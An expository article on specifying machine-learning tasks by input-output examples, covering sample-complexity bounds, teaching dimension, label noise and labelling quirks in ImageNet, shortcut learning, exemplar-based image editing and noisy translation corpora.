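# Specifying tasks by input-output examples: what examples can convey and how many are needed

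## What it means to specify a task by examples

Specifying a task by examples means giving a learner pairs of inputs and correct outputs, from which it infers what to do with new inputs. The usual alternative is to state what is wanted in an instruction, a rule or a formula that scores results. Much of machine learning uses examples because people often cannot state what they want in these ways. The textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives driving, speech recognition and image understanding as tasks that people do routinely but cannot describe in enough detail to write a program. People can still say what is in a photograph, so they supply the outputs and the machine infers the rule.

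The learner may be a person, a program that starts with almost no knowledge of the subject, or a language model already trained on a lot of text. How much the learner can infer from a given set of examples depends heavily on which of these it is.

### One task, stated twice

The psychologist Tenenbaum used a guessing game to study how people generalise. In the game, a short program takes a whole number from 1 to 100 and returns yes or no, and the player has to work out which numbers get a yes. Suppose the rule is "yes for powers of two". The same task could be specified by a few examples: 2 yes, 8 yes, 16 yes, 10 no.

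The rule is short and covers all hundred numbers, but it is only useful to someone who knows what a power of two is. Even then, it leaves some cases unclear. Mathematically, 1 is a power of two (two to the power zero), but many people would leave it out. The rule also doesn't specify what the program should do if somebody types "eight" as a word.

Suppose a player has to work out a rule about the numbers from 1 to 100, and is told that 2, 8 and 16 get a yes and 10 gets a no. These examples require no vocabulary for describing the rule, but they give the answer for only four numbers and leave the other ninety-six open. "Powers of two" fits them, and so do "powers of two below 20", "even numbers except 10" and "2, 8 and 16 and nothing else". A player who guesses that 64 gets a yes is relying on something that is not in the examples.

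A *task* assigns a wanted output to every input that may come up. An *example* is one input together with the output wanted for it. Papers on language models often call this a demonstration, but that word is better kept for a recorded sequence of situations and actions by someone doing a task well, such as a person steering a robot arm. An *explicit goal* is a statement of what is wanted, in the form of an instruction, a rule, or a reward function (a formula that scores behaviour). A *candidate rule* is any mapping from inputs to outputs that the learner could end up with. When the examples fit more than one candidate rule, as the four above do, the task is ambiguous. A *prior* is whatever makes a learner favour some candidate rules before it has seen an example.

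### Why the learner needs a prior

A yes/no rule on the numbers from 1 to 100 gives one of two answers for each number, so there are 2^100 such rules, about 1.3 × 10^30. The four examples leave 2^96 of them. For any number not among the four, such as 64, each remaining rule can be paired with another that differs from it only at that number, so exactly half the remaining rules give yes and half give no. Further examples reduce the number of remaining rules, but those rules still split evenly on every number the player has not seen. A learner that gave them all equal weight could therefore do no better than chance on unseen numbers.

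This pairing of twins is the main step in the proof of the no-free-lunch theorem. In Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's version, any learning method that sees fewer examples than half the number of possible inputs can do badly on some yes/no task that another method would learn perfectly. On that task, it has at least a one-in-seven chance of ending up with an error rate of an eighth or more.

A rule can fit every example and still do poorly on new inputs. The same book describes a rule that stores every example, returns the stored answer for any input it has seen, and answers no to everything else. It makes no errors on its examples, but in the book's illustration, where the correct answer is yes for half of all inputs, it is wrong half the time on new ones.

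A bias towards some explanations over others does help, and the book illustrates this with animals. Rats that fall ill after eating an unfamiliar food avoid that food afterwards. When experimenters replaced the nausea with an electric shock, the rats did not learn to avoid the food, even after repeated trials. Skinner's pigeons lacked such a bias. A machine fed them at regular intervals whatever they did, and each bird came to repeat whatever it had been doing when the food arrived. The rats' built-in bias lets them learn quickly which foods make them ill but prevents them from linking food to shocks. In general, a learner with a stronger prior needs fewer examples, but there are more tasks it cannot learn at all.

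How much the no-free-lunch theorem matters in practice depends on whether the tasks people care about resemble random picks from all 2^100 lists. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that they do not. A random list of answers almost never has a description shorter than itself, and the chance of shortening one by even 20 bits is at most about one in 500,000. The answers in real datasets compress well. Neural networks also favor compressible answers, even on kinds of data they weren't designed for. Networks built for photographs did provably well on tables of non-visual data reshaped into images, and GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave exponentially higher probability to number sequences with short formulas. Untrained language models with random weights showed some of the same preference.

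A general preference for simple rules can therefore work across many subjects, so the common reading of the theorem, that every problem needs its own specially built learner, looks too strong. But this preference is still a prior, and it can't always decide between rules, since "powers of two" and "powers of two below 20" are both simple.

Different learners can have different priors. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) ran the number game on people and on large language models. People switched flexibly between using mathematical rules and using closeness to the numbers shown, and could generalise from a single example. The models relied more on mathematical rules and needed more examples.

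### How many random examples are enough

In its simplest form, the prior is a finite list of N candidate rules, one of them correct, with no preference among them. Examples come at random from some source, their outputs are all correct, and the learner picks any rule on the list that fits them all. A rule is bad if it gives the wrong output on more than a fraction ε of the inputs from that source.

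A bad rule agrees with one random example with probability at most 1 − ε, and with m of them in a row with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). There are at most N bad rules, so the chance that any bad rule survives is at most N·e^(−εm). Requiring this to be no more than δ and solving for m gives the standard bound:

m ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε

With that many examples, the learner's rule has error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The bound depends on the number of candidates only through its logarithm, which ties it to the length of the rule in bits. For example, a learner that considers every 20-bit rule has 2^20 candidates, or about a million. *Occam's Razor*, a textbook chapter on short rules and prediction, shows that finding a short enough rule that fits the examples is sufficient for learning.

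At ε = δ = 0.05, a rule that takes 20 bits to write needs at most 338 examples, and a rule of 1,000 bits needs at most 13,923. Each further bit adds about 14 examples. For the 20-bit rule, raising confidence by cutting δ to 0.001 increases the number only to 416, while raising accuracy by cutting ε to 0.01 increases it to 1,686.

These worst-case guarantees can be very loose. For the number game with all 2^100 rules allowed, the formula gives 1,447 random draws, but roughly 300 draws would already include about 95 of the hundred numbers.

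A rule with an error of 5% can also miss most of the task. Only seven of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 are powers of two. A rule that answers yes only to 2 and 8 misses the other five, but if all the numbers are equally likely, its error is just 5% and it counts as a success.

Real priors are seldom a flat list. Goldblum and colleagues use a version of the bound in which each candidate rule h has a prior weight P(h), with the weights adding up to one. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error on new inputs exceeds the error on n examples by no more than

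√[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

To hold that gap to 0.05 with δ = 0.05, a rule with a weight of one in 2^20 needs 3,372 examples, and a rule with half the total weight needs 738. Both figures are higher than 338 because this formula doesn't assume that the rule fits every example, which matters once some of the outputs are wrong. A prior reduces the number of examples needed only if it favours the right rule, and the formula gives a larger number if the right rule has a tiny weight.

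Both bounds hold only if the inputs on which the learner is judged come from the same source as the examples. This condition can fail in spam filtering. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David point out that a spammer may try to mislead a filter's designer, and a filter that did well on last year's mail has no guarantee against senders who have since deliberately changed their wording.

### Examples that a teacher chooses

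Many randomly chosen examples repeat what earlier ones have settled. In *On the Complexity of Teaching*, Goldman and Kearns (1992) asked how few examples are enough if a helpful teacher who knows the rule picks them. They define the *teaching dimension* of a set of candidate rules as the fewest examples such a teacher needs to single out the hardest rule in the set. To stop the teacher and learner from agreeing on a secret code, they require the examples to work for every learner that sticks to rules consistent with the examples it has seen.

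In one of their instances, which has five yes/no features, five examples are enough to teach a rule that joins conditions with "and". In a mail filter, the rule could be to flag a message if the sender is unknown, it contains a link, and it asks for money.

| Known sender | Has a link | Sent at a weekend | Over a page long | Asks for money | Flag it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
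| no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| yes | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| no | no | no | no | yes | no |
| no | yes | no | no | no | no |

The first two rows show that weekends and length do not matter. Each of the other three differs from the first row in one condition and has the answer no, so that condition must be part of the rule. There are 243 "and" rules over five features (each feature must be present, must be absent, or makes no difference), and only one of them fits all five rows. For the same set of rules, the bound for random examples is 170, and that is only enough for an error below 5%. With a hundred features, three of them relevant, the teacher still needs five examples, while the bound for random examples rises to 2,258.

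All of this depends on the learner knowing that the rule is an "and" rule. If the learner allows for any rule, the five rows leave the answers for 27 of the 32 possible messages open.

Having a teacher choose the examples does not always make the task easier. Goldman and Kearns also consider a set containing one rule that says yes to every input and, for each input, a rule that says yes to everything except that one. To show that there are no exceptions, the teacher has to present every possible input, which takes a million examples if there are a million inputs. Yet 337 random examples are enough to get the error under 5%, because missing one exception in a million barely affects the error. The teacher also needs far fewer examples if the learner prefers some rules to others in a suitable order. *Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching* (2019) describes a variant in which the examples need only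 make the target the most preferred of the rules that fit them. A learner that assumes there are no exceptions until it sees one needs no examples for the rule that always says yes, and one for each of the other rules.

### Examples in training and examples in a prompt

There are two main ways to give examples to a neural network. One is training, in which an algorithm uses the examples to make lasting changes to the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. This is called *fine-tuning* when the network has already been trained on something else. The other is *in-context learning*, in which the examples are placed in the prompt before a new input and the model infers the task from them. The weights don't change, so the effect lasts only while the examples remain in the prompt, and the number of examples is limited to what the prompt can hold.

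Fine-tuning and in-context learning can lead the same model to different rules from the same examples. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on artificial languages, sets of strings that follow a fixed grammar. After enough fine-tuning examples, such as 512, every model separated valid from invalid strings almost perfectly. The paper compared in-context learning at no more than 32 examples, the most that every model could fit in its prompt, and the results varied widely between models. Fine-tuning did better on new strings from the language taught. Repeating examples in the prompt made results worse, since the copies took up room that new examples could have used.

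Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, found that models overall generalised more flexibly from information in the prompt than from the same information learned through finetuning. They tested several kinds of inference, including reversals, where a model that has learned a relation in one direction has to use it in the other. This is compatible with the previous result, which concerns more strings of the kind taught, because the tests here concern conclusions that the training material never stated. What a learner gets from examples therefore depends on how it takes them in, as well as on what it already knows.

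### Two separate questions

Anyone who specifies a task by examples has to ask what the examples can convey and how many to collect. *Expressiveness* refers to which tasks, and which details of a task, a set of examples can specify for a given learner. The *sample requirement* is the number of examples needed to reach a stated level of error.

A few examples can be enough to get close to the right rule even when no finite number identifies it exactly. *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* (2015) notes an infinite family of rules in which no finite set of examples singles out any member. Yet the family's VC dimension, a measure of richness that governs how many random examples a learner needs to get close to the right rule, is only 1.

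In a simpler version of the number game, every example comes from the numbers 1 to 20. A player can soon stop making mistakes on those numbers, but a thousand more examples from the same range will not show whether the answer for 32 is yes or no. A single example that includes 32 would show this.

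## Image classifiers: labelled photographs and wrong labels

A computer receives a photograph as a grid of numbers. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers, contains 150,528 numbers, and no single number is enough to tell whether it shows a dog. The numbers change a lot when the same dog turns its head or walks into the shade. A programmer could try to write rules that identify dogs by their ears and fur, but would then need a rule for finding ears and fur in the numbers, and nobody managed to write one that worked across ordinary photographs.

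Written definitions can help people identify dogs. WordNet, a database of English words and their meanings, defines a whippet as a "small slender dog of greyhound type developed in England", which is useful to somebody who can already recognise a greyhound.

ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, took the place of the missing rules. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the version that became a standard test. It has 1,281,167 training photographs in 1,000 classes, with 732 to 1,300 photographs per class and one label per photograph. Dogs are divided into 120 breeds with no general "dog" class, so a mongrel has no class of its own.

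The organisers found candidate photographs by typing WordNet's terms into search engines, in English and several other languages. They then showed paid online workers a grid of candidates with the definition of one class and a link to Wikipedia, and asked which pictures contained that object. They included a photograph if it received a convincing majority of the votes. The number of votes needed depended on the class, since workers agreed about cats much sooner than about Burmese cats. The workers therefore used a written description of each class to choose the examples given to the machine.

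### One training step

Suppose the next photograph in training has the label "whippet". The network combines the pixel values with its weights, layer by layer, and produces a score for each of the 1,000 classes. It then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. It might give 0.50 to "Italian greyhound", 0.20 to "whippet" and 0.30 to the other classes combined.

The loss measures how bad this prediction is. Classifiers usually use the negative logarithm of the probability given to the labelled class, which here is −ln 0.20, or about 1.61. A network that gives every class a probability of 0.001 has a loss of 6.91, and one that gives the labelled class a probability of 1 has a loss of zero.

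The training algorithm then uses calculus to find whether a slight increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. The labelled class's score gets an upward push of one minus its probability, and every other class's score gets a downward push equal to its probability. So "whippet" gets an upward push of 0.80, "Italian greyhound" gets a downward push of 0.50, and the remaining classes get downward pushes totalling 0.30. After a small step, the network might give "whippet" a probability of 0.22 for this photograph, and the loss would be 1.51.

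In practice the algorithm averages these pushes over a batch of photographs. With batches of 128, one pass through ImageNet takes about 10,000 steps, and training makes many passes. The algorithm doesn't check the label, so if the photograph really shows an Italian greyhound, the step makes the network slightly worse.

### Why random errors do limited damage

Suppose a network can barely tell apart a group of photographs that all show whippets. Only 60% are labelled "whippet", while 25% are labelled "Italian greyhound" and 15% have various other labels. Averaged over these photographs, training pushes each class's score in proportion to the share of labels naming that class minus the probability the network gives it. The pushes average to zero when the probabilities equal the shares, so the network settles at a probability of 0.60 for "whippet". Since "whippet" is still the most probable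 class, a classifier that reports only its top answer gets these photographs right, although 40% of the labels were wrong.

This only works if the network treats similar photographs alike. A network that memorised each one separately would reproduce every wrong label.

For two classes, Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, worked out how much random errors cost. Each label is wrong with probability η, independently of the input. Take a candidate rule that gives the wrong output on a fraction d of inputs. It disagrees with a label in two situations:

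- the rule is wrong and the label is right, with probability d(1 − η);
- the rule is right and the label is wrong, with probability (1 − d)η.

Adding these gives a disagreement rate of η + d(1 − 2η). For the correct rule, d is zero and the rate is η. Every other rule has a higher rate as long as η is below one half, so with enough examples the rule that fits best is the correct one, or close to it. At one half the labels carry no information, and above one half the opposite of the correct rule fits better.

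The errors do shrink the gap between good and bad rules, by a factor of 1 − 2η. Chance variation in a measured rate falls only with the square root of the number of examples, so a gap half as wide takes four times as many examples to see. The requirement therefore grows by 1/(1 − 2η)². Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, writes out the full bound, using the same ε, δ and N as the bound for correct labels in the previous section:

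m ≥ 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)

The table applies it to a rule of 20 bits with ε = δ = 0.05.

| Wrong labels (η) | Disagreement of the correct rule | Disagreement of a rule with 5% error | Growth in requirement | Examples sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0% | 0% | 5% | 1 | 14,042 |
| 20% | 20% | 23% | 2.8 | 39,005 |
| 40% | 40% | 41% | 25 | 351,037 |
| 45% | 45% | 45.5% | 100 | 1,404,146 |

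The growth factors are more reliable than the totals. With correct labels, the simpler bound required only 338 examples, and the increase to 14,042 comes from dividing by ε² instead of ε. Angluin and Laird mention a later improvement by Laird that removes the extra ε, and *Noise in Classification* (2020) also needs only 1/ε for random errors, keeping 1/ε² for errors of any kind. The factor for noise remains after these improvements. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* gives a bound with a single 1/ε that still grows with the inverse square of the distance between η and one half.

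The learner doesn't need to know the error rate η in advance. The correct rule disagrees with a fraction η of the labels, so the learner can estimate η from the lowest disagreement rate among all the candidate rules. But Angluin and Laird proved that finding the best-fitting rule can be computationally intractable even for simple "and" rules, so a learner with enough examples may still be unable to use them.

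### A hundred random labels for every correct one

With more than two classes, the correct label can still be the most common one for a given kind of image even when wrong labels outnumber right ones, because the wrong labels are spread over many classes. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, tested how many wrong labels neural networks can tolerate. They took a fixed set of correctly labelled images, added copies with random labels, and measured accuracy on a correctly labelled test set.

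| Images | Random labels per clean label | Accuracy still reached |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits, 10 classes) | 100 | over 90% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 10 | over 85% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 5 | over 70%, counting any of the network's five best guesses |

At the most extreme setting for digits, about 11 of every 101 labels were right, compared with 10.1 expected by chance. The wrong labels mostly cancelled out within each batch, leaving a weak push in the right direction. Larger batches helped, as this explanation predicts.

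The same images appeared again with different labels, so the network couldn't simply have stored one answer for each. But Rolnick and colleagues also ran a version on digits in which all the wrongly labelled images were new, and got essentially the same results.

The set-up made noise easier to tolerate because it added random labels without removing correct ones, so the noisiest training sets were also by far the largest. For 90% accuracy on digits, a network needed about 2,000 clean labels when each came with ten random ones, and about 10,000 when each came with fifty. The total rose from 22,000 labels to 510,000, 23 times as many. The share of labels known to be right fell from 1 in 11 to 1 in 51, a factor of 4.64, and the square of that factor is 21.5. The number of labels needed therefore grew at close to the inverse-square rate in Angluin and Laird's theorem, although the theorem doesn't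 cover ten classes or neural networks.

Rolnick and colleagues also tried errors that favoured particular classes, with twenty noisy labels for every clean one. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the most common wrong label was almost as common as the right one. Favouring the classes that networks most easily confuse did slightly less harm than favouring random ones. In all these tests, the chance of a wrong label depended only on the class of the image, so two photographs of whippets were equally likely to be mislabelled, whatever else was in them.

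### Errors that follow a pattern

Real annotators make more mistakes on some photographs than on others. Angluin and Laird give a small example of what can go wrong, with two kinds of input, a and b, that should both be labelled yes. Kind a makes up 10% of the examples, and 60% of its labels are wrong. Kind b makes up the other 90%, and 48% of its labels are wrong. Overall, 49.2% of labels are wrong, which looks tolerable because it is under half.

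The correct rule disagrees with 49.2% of the labels. A rule that accepts b and rejects a disagrees with 47.2%, so the wrong rule fits better. More examples would only make the learner more certain of the wrong rule. The right label has to be more common than the wrong one for each kind of input, which the average error rate does not show.

If that condition holds, the pattern of errors matters much less. Diochnos considers an adversary who can choose whether to flip each label in a random share of the examples, always below half. Choosing the best-fitting rule then takes no more examples than with purely random errors.

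Random errors in 40% of the labels multiply the number of examples needed by 25, but an adversary who can also choose the inputs can make the task impossible to learn by controlling fewer than 5% of the examples. Diochnos presents a proof of this, due to Kearns and Li. Suppose two candidate rules differ only on one kind of photograph, which makes up 5% of all inputs, and the learner has to get its error below 5%. The adversary controls a share η of the examples and uses all of them to show that kind of photograph with the wrong label. At η = 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8%, wrong labels for it are exactly as common as right ones. The examples then look the same whichever rule is correct, so adding more doesn't help.

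Nobody set out to sabotage ImageNet. Its labels do contain patterns, however, and most of them come from how its makers collected them.

### What one label per photograph leaves out

A photograph usually shows several things, and an ImageNet label names one of them. For *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) took 10,000 validation photographs, ten from each class, and asked new annotators to identify every object and choose the main one. The annotators found objects from at least two ImageNet classes in 2,156 of the photographs. In 650 of these, most annotators chose a main object that didn't match the ImageNet label.

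One ImageNet class is "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet. In these photographs, the person wearing the helmet is often also wearing a military uniform, which is another ImageNet class. Annotators tend to choose "military uniform", while trained networks answer "pickelhaube". Tsipras and colleagues think the networks probably learned that uniforms are common in photographs labelled "pickelhaube", but the helmets are rare in photographs labelled "military uniform".

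Across all the photographs where people thought the main object was not the labelled one, networks still predicted the label much more often than they would have by choosing at random among the objects. They had learned an unwritten labelling convention. An ImageNet label records the search that found the photograph, and a person searching for a rare helmet gets pictures of that helmet, whatever else is in them.

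The original annotators corrected little of this because they saw one proposed class at a time and weren't told the other 999. A person who can't tell 24 terrier breeds apart will tend to say yes when asked whether a picture contains a particular one. When Tsipras and colleagues repeated the question for other classes, annotators accepted another label at least as often as the ImageNet label for nearly 40% of the photographs. They accepted far fewer labels when they had to choose between them side by side.

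Some classes on the list overlap, such as "rifle" and "assault rifle", or "maillot" and "maillot, tank suit". For several ambiguous pairs, none of the networks that Tsipras and colleagues examined did much better than chance at telling the two classes apart. More photographs collected in the same way probably wouldn't help, because the examples themselves don't separate the classes.

Estimates of how many labels are wrong depend heavily on what the checkers are asked. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test photographs and found five errors, so 99.7% of the labels were correct. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) rechecked the validation set and judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect. They also found that 33.3% of the photographs should have more than one label and that 3.8% contain no object from any ImageNet class. Part of the difference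 is probably because the earlier check verified proposed labels, which people accept too readily.

Volkov and colleagues also argue that nobody could have got all this right in one pass, because annotators find problems with the definitions only as they work. The task was therefore never fully specified, even for the people writing the labels.

Training labels have similar problems. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) reports that in one earlier relabelling project, models trained on part of the training photographs agreed with the labels on about 90% of the rest. The other 10% or so includes both wrong labels and mistakes by the models, so it is a rough estimate of how many labels somebody would have to inspect rather than of how many are wrong.

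### When the test labels are wrong too

Researchers usually check whether a network has learned the intended task by testing it on more labelled examples. If the same process produced the training and test labels, learning the annotators' habits raises the network's test score.

Other test sets have wrong labels too, as ImageNet does. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten widely used test sets, and people then checked the flagged labels. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. Correcting or removing them didn't change the ranking of models, so comparisons between models may still be valid despite errors that would make their individual scores misleading.

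Wrong labels matter more as models get better. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) collected new labels for the validation set and found that recent models had begun to match the new labels more often than the original ImageNet labels did. *When does dough become a bagel?* reviewed every answer still marked wrong for a few top models on a version of the test that accepts several labels per photograph, and found that nearly half were correct.

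The corrected labels from Volkov and colleagues raised the scores of some models much more than others. Models trained on labelled images gained at most 1.2% in accuracy, while multimodal language models, which take both pictures and text as input, gained 5–6%. A likely reason is that networks trained on ImageNet labels had learned the quirks of its labelling along with its classes, so some of their answers counted as correct under the old labels but would not under better ones. Language models learned the classes mostly from other data, so the old labels counted some of their answers as wrong for not matching those quirks.

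### Backgrounds and watermarks

A photograph also contains a lot that its label doesn't describe. Suppose nearly every training photograph of a sheepdog also shows a green field. The rules "label it sheepdog if there is a sheepdog" and "label it sheepdog if there is a green field" then fit almost all the same examples. Only photographs that show one without the other, such as a sheepdog in a kitchen, are evidence for one rule over the other. If 1% of a class of 1,300 photographs are like that, 13 photographs provide this evidence.

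When a model relies on an easy cue of this kind that stops working outside the training data, researchers call it shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (2025) credits Geirhos and colleagues, in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), with identifying it as a fundamental limitation of deep learning. The cue can also be something added to the photograph, such as the watermarks in ImageNet that *Mark My Words* (2023) discusses. If most of the photographs in one class came from a website that watermarks its pictures, the watermark would predict the label very well.

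Shortcuts are a separate problem from label noise, because a shortcut can fit the examples even when every label is correct. Collecting more photographs from the same sources doesn't help much, because they repeat the same coincidence. The classifier will also have high accuracy on test photographs from those sources. An agent that acts on a shortcut can do more damage than a classifier, but in both cases the examples don't distinguish the shortcut from the intended task.

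One remedy is to require a more detailed output. In 2011 the ImageNet competition added a task in which the program also has to draw a box around the object. Russakovsky and colleagues explain that this was meant to test whether programs had learned the object's appearance rather than its surroundings. A rule that relies on the field can still produce the word "sheepdog", but it will have trouble putting the box in the right place. By 2012, 523,966 of the training photographs came with boxes.

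### Classes named in text

People now commonly specify an image class by writing its name. CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million images paired with text from the internet. To turn it into a classifier, a user writes a short caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and the model picks the caption that best matches the picture. With a multimodal language model, a user can list the classes in the prompt or explain in a sentence what counts as a dog. Neither method needs labelled photographs for the new task, though both depend on the enormous number of images and texts used to train the model.

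A class name can be ambiguous. The names "maillot" and "maillot, tank suit", for example, don't specify where one class ends and the other begins, so a model can't reliably separate the two from the names alone, even if its training data included both terms. A written definition can settle such a case if the writer thinks of it. Labelled photographs can convey a distinction the writer never put into words, provided the labels are consistent about it, so they remain useful where a class depends on a convention or on expert judgement.

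Example pictures can also go directly into a prompt. *Show Me the Change You Want* (2026) describes systems that let the user mark an object in one picture, instead of naming it, and that find the matching object in a second picture.

### Edits shown by a before-and-after pair

Examples are especially useful for specifying image edits. A photographer may want a particular faded look or way of redrawing faces, and find it easier to show one finished picture than to describe the effect. The prompt then contains an image before the edit, the same image after it, and a new image to edit the same way.

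*CrossPair* (2026) traces the idea back to work on image analogies in 2001 and to Bar and colleagues' *Visual Prompting* in 2022. Bar and colleagues put the two example images and the new image into a grid with one empty space, which they filled using a model trained to complete missing parts of pictures. This was in-context learning with pictures, since the same model could do different tasks depending on the example in the grid. Later systems compress the pair into a code for the edit, or translate it into text. *CrossPair* feeds the pair into an existing image editor through two routes, one for what the pictures show and one for their detailed appearance. It treats transferring an edit from a single pair as already established.

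It is harder to establish how precisely a pair conveys an edit. A pair that shows a red car turning blue could mean that cars become blue, that red things become blue, or that the largest object does. If the new picture shows a green bicycle in front of a red door, the three readings give different results. The grid puzzles in a later section have the same form, but they have exact answers that a program can check.

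*Towards Efficient Exemplar Based Image Editing with Multimodal VLMs* (2025) found no standard dataset for testing photo edits specified by example, so it assembled 170 cases, each with a before-and-after pair, a new image and a reference result. It scored the results on seven measures, some of closeness to the reference and others of faithfulness to the pair. On one of the faithfulness measures, the reported averages ranged from 0.09 to 0.16, each with a plus-or-minus of more than 0.8. The paper notes that one competing method had been optimised for that measure, which probably explains its relatively high score.

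A year later, *EditTransfer++* (2026) criticised a newer test for being too uniform. In the test's editing section, each type of edit looked almost the same every time, so a model could do well by recognising the type and producing its usual version, without using any details from the example pair. *EditTransfer++* built a test in which the same type of edit takes different forms. It reports that its own system followed the examples more faithfully than three earlier systems and preserved more of the new picture. These results support a claim of progress, but they come from the system's developers, who also designed the test.

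*Delta-Adapter* (2026) scores separately whether the edit matches the example and whether the rest of the picture stays the same. A system that returned the new image untouched would score perfectly on the second measure and fail the first. Human judges also saw the example pair, the new image and two candidate results, and picked the better result. This ranks the systems, but the winner of a comparison may still have got the edit wrong. In at least one question, the judges were also told in words that the edit was a change to a person's body shape, so they could check the results against that description instead of relying on the pair alone.

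## Machine translation: millions of sentence pairs

A translation system has to produce a whole sentence rather than choose from a fixed list of classes, as an image classifier does. Most sentences have several good translations, so nobody can list the right answers in advance. It is also hard to write down what makes one translation better than another.

Developers have trained translation systems on sentences paired with their translations into another language. Well-resourced language pairs such as English and German often have millions of these sentence pairs, according to *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026), while other language pairs may have only thousands. Many of these pairs come from institutions that publish in several languages, such as the European Parliament. The Parliament's translators wrote for readers, and the pairs do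 not record why they chose one wording over another, so the network can learn their standards only from the translations themselves.

The network reads the source sentence and predicts the translation one word at a time. (In practice it predicts pieces of words, often from a vocabulary of about 50,000.) At each step in training it also has the words that the human translator wrote up to that point, and it gives a probability to every possible next word. For a source sentence S and a translation with the words t₁ to tₙ, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Translate*, use this loss:

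−[ln P(t₁ | S) + ln P(t₂ | S, t₁) + … + ln P(tₙ | S, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)]

Each term is the same loss an image classifier uses, with words in place of classes, so a 25-word translation provides 25 classification examples. The loss depends only on the words this translator used. If the translator wrote "begin" and the network favoured "start", the loss goes up, although both words are fine.

### How quality grew with the corpus

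Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, measured how corpus size affected the performance of translation systems of that time. They trained English-to-Spanish systems on 385.7 million English words with their Spanish translations, and on smaller fractions of that corpus, down to 1/1024. They compared a neural network with the older statistical method, which assembles translations from short phrase pairs found in the corpus. They scored the translations with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one.

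| English words in the corpus | Sentence pairs, at 25 words each | Neural | Statistical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | about 15,000 | 1.6 | 16.4 |
| 24.1 million | about 1 million | 25.7 | 24.7 |
| 385.7 million | about 15 million | 31.1 | 28.4 |

With the least training data, the neural network was useless. Given a headline about a Republican strategy to counter Obama's re-election, it produced fluent Spanish about a coordinating body for the announcement of self-determination. It had learned the style of official Spanish before it could connect the Spanish with the English. With 1/64 of the corpus, or about 6 million words, it still called the strategy "Syrian" instead of Republican, and with 1/32 or more it translated the headline correctly.

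The statistical system gained about 1.2 points on average each time the corpus doubled. The network gained 24 points over the first six doublings and about 5 over the last four, so its returns were also diminishing by then.

Koehn and Knowles also gave the statistical system a model of Spanish built from 2 billion words of text. This raised its score on the full corpus from 28.4 to 30.4, close to the network's 31.1. A system can learn part of the task, how to write Spanish, from Spanish text alone, without sentence pairs.

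### Errors that cancel out and errors that teach a rule

Very large corpora often come from the web and can be messy. In *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation*, Khayrallah and Koehn (2018) checked 200 German–English pairs from one web crawl by hand and found only 23% acceptable. In 41% the two sentences were not translations of each other, in 20% both sides were in the same language, and in a further 4% the "translation" was a copy of the source. When they added an equal amount of data from this crawl to a clean corpus, the neural system's score fell from 27.2 BLEU to 17.3, while the statistical system's rose slightly, from 24.0 to 25.2.

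To find out which errors caused the damage, they created several kinds of artificial noise and added one kind at a time. The table shows the BLEU scores for some of them. "5%" means the added pairs equaled 5% of the clean corpus, and "100%" means there were as many bad pairs as clean ones.

| Pairs added to the clean corpus | Neural, 5% | Neural, 100% | Statistical, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 27.2 | 24.0 |
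| German with the translation of some other sentence | 26.5 | 25.3 | 23.4 |
| German with the English words in random order | 27.0 | 26.1 | 22.9 |
| German with a French translation | 26.7 | 25.0 | 23.4 |
| German with a copy of the same German | 17.6 | 3.2 | 21.1 |

Shuffled pairs, which match each German sentence with a random English one, did little harm even when they made up half the corpus. Because the mismatches are random, the wrong words mostly cancel out, as random labels do for image classifiers.

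Training pairs whose target sentence was a copy of the source severely damaged translation quality. Every such pair supports the same rule, and a network can predict every word of the copy from the source. When Khayrallah and Koehn added copied pairs at 20% of the size of the clean corpus, 60% of the network's output sentences were identical to the input. Its quality on separate test sentences rose early in training, then fell as it fitted the copies.

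Copies can do this even when they make up less than 5% of all pairs, probably partly because of how systems choose their output. They search for the sentence with the highest probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its words. Suppose a network gives a probability of 0.05 to starting a copy of a 20-word sentence and 0.99 to each further word. The complete copy has a probability of about 0.04. A real translation has several reasonable choices for most words, so the probability is split among them. If each chosen word gets 0.7, the complete translation has a probability of 0.95 × 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008, which makes the copy about fifty times more probable. Khayrallah and Koehn cite a finding that fits this explanation. Ott and colleagues (2018) found that copies do more damage as the system searches through more alternatives.

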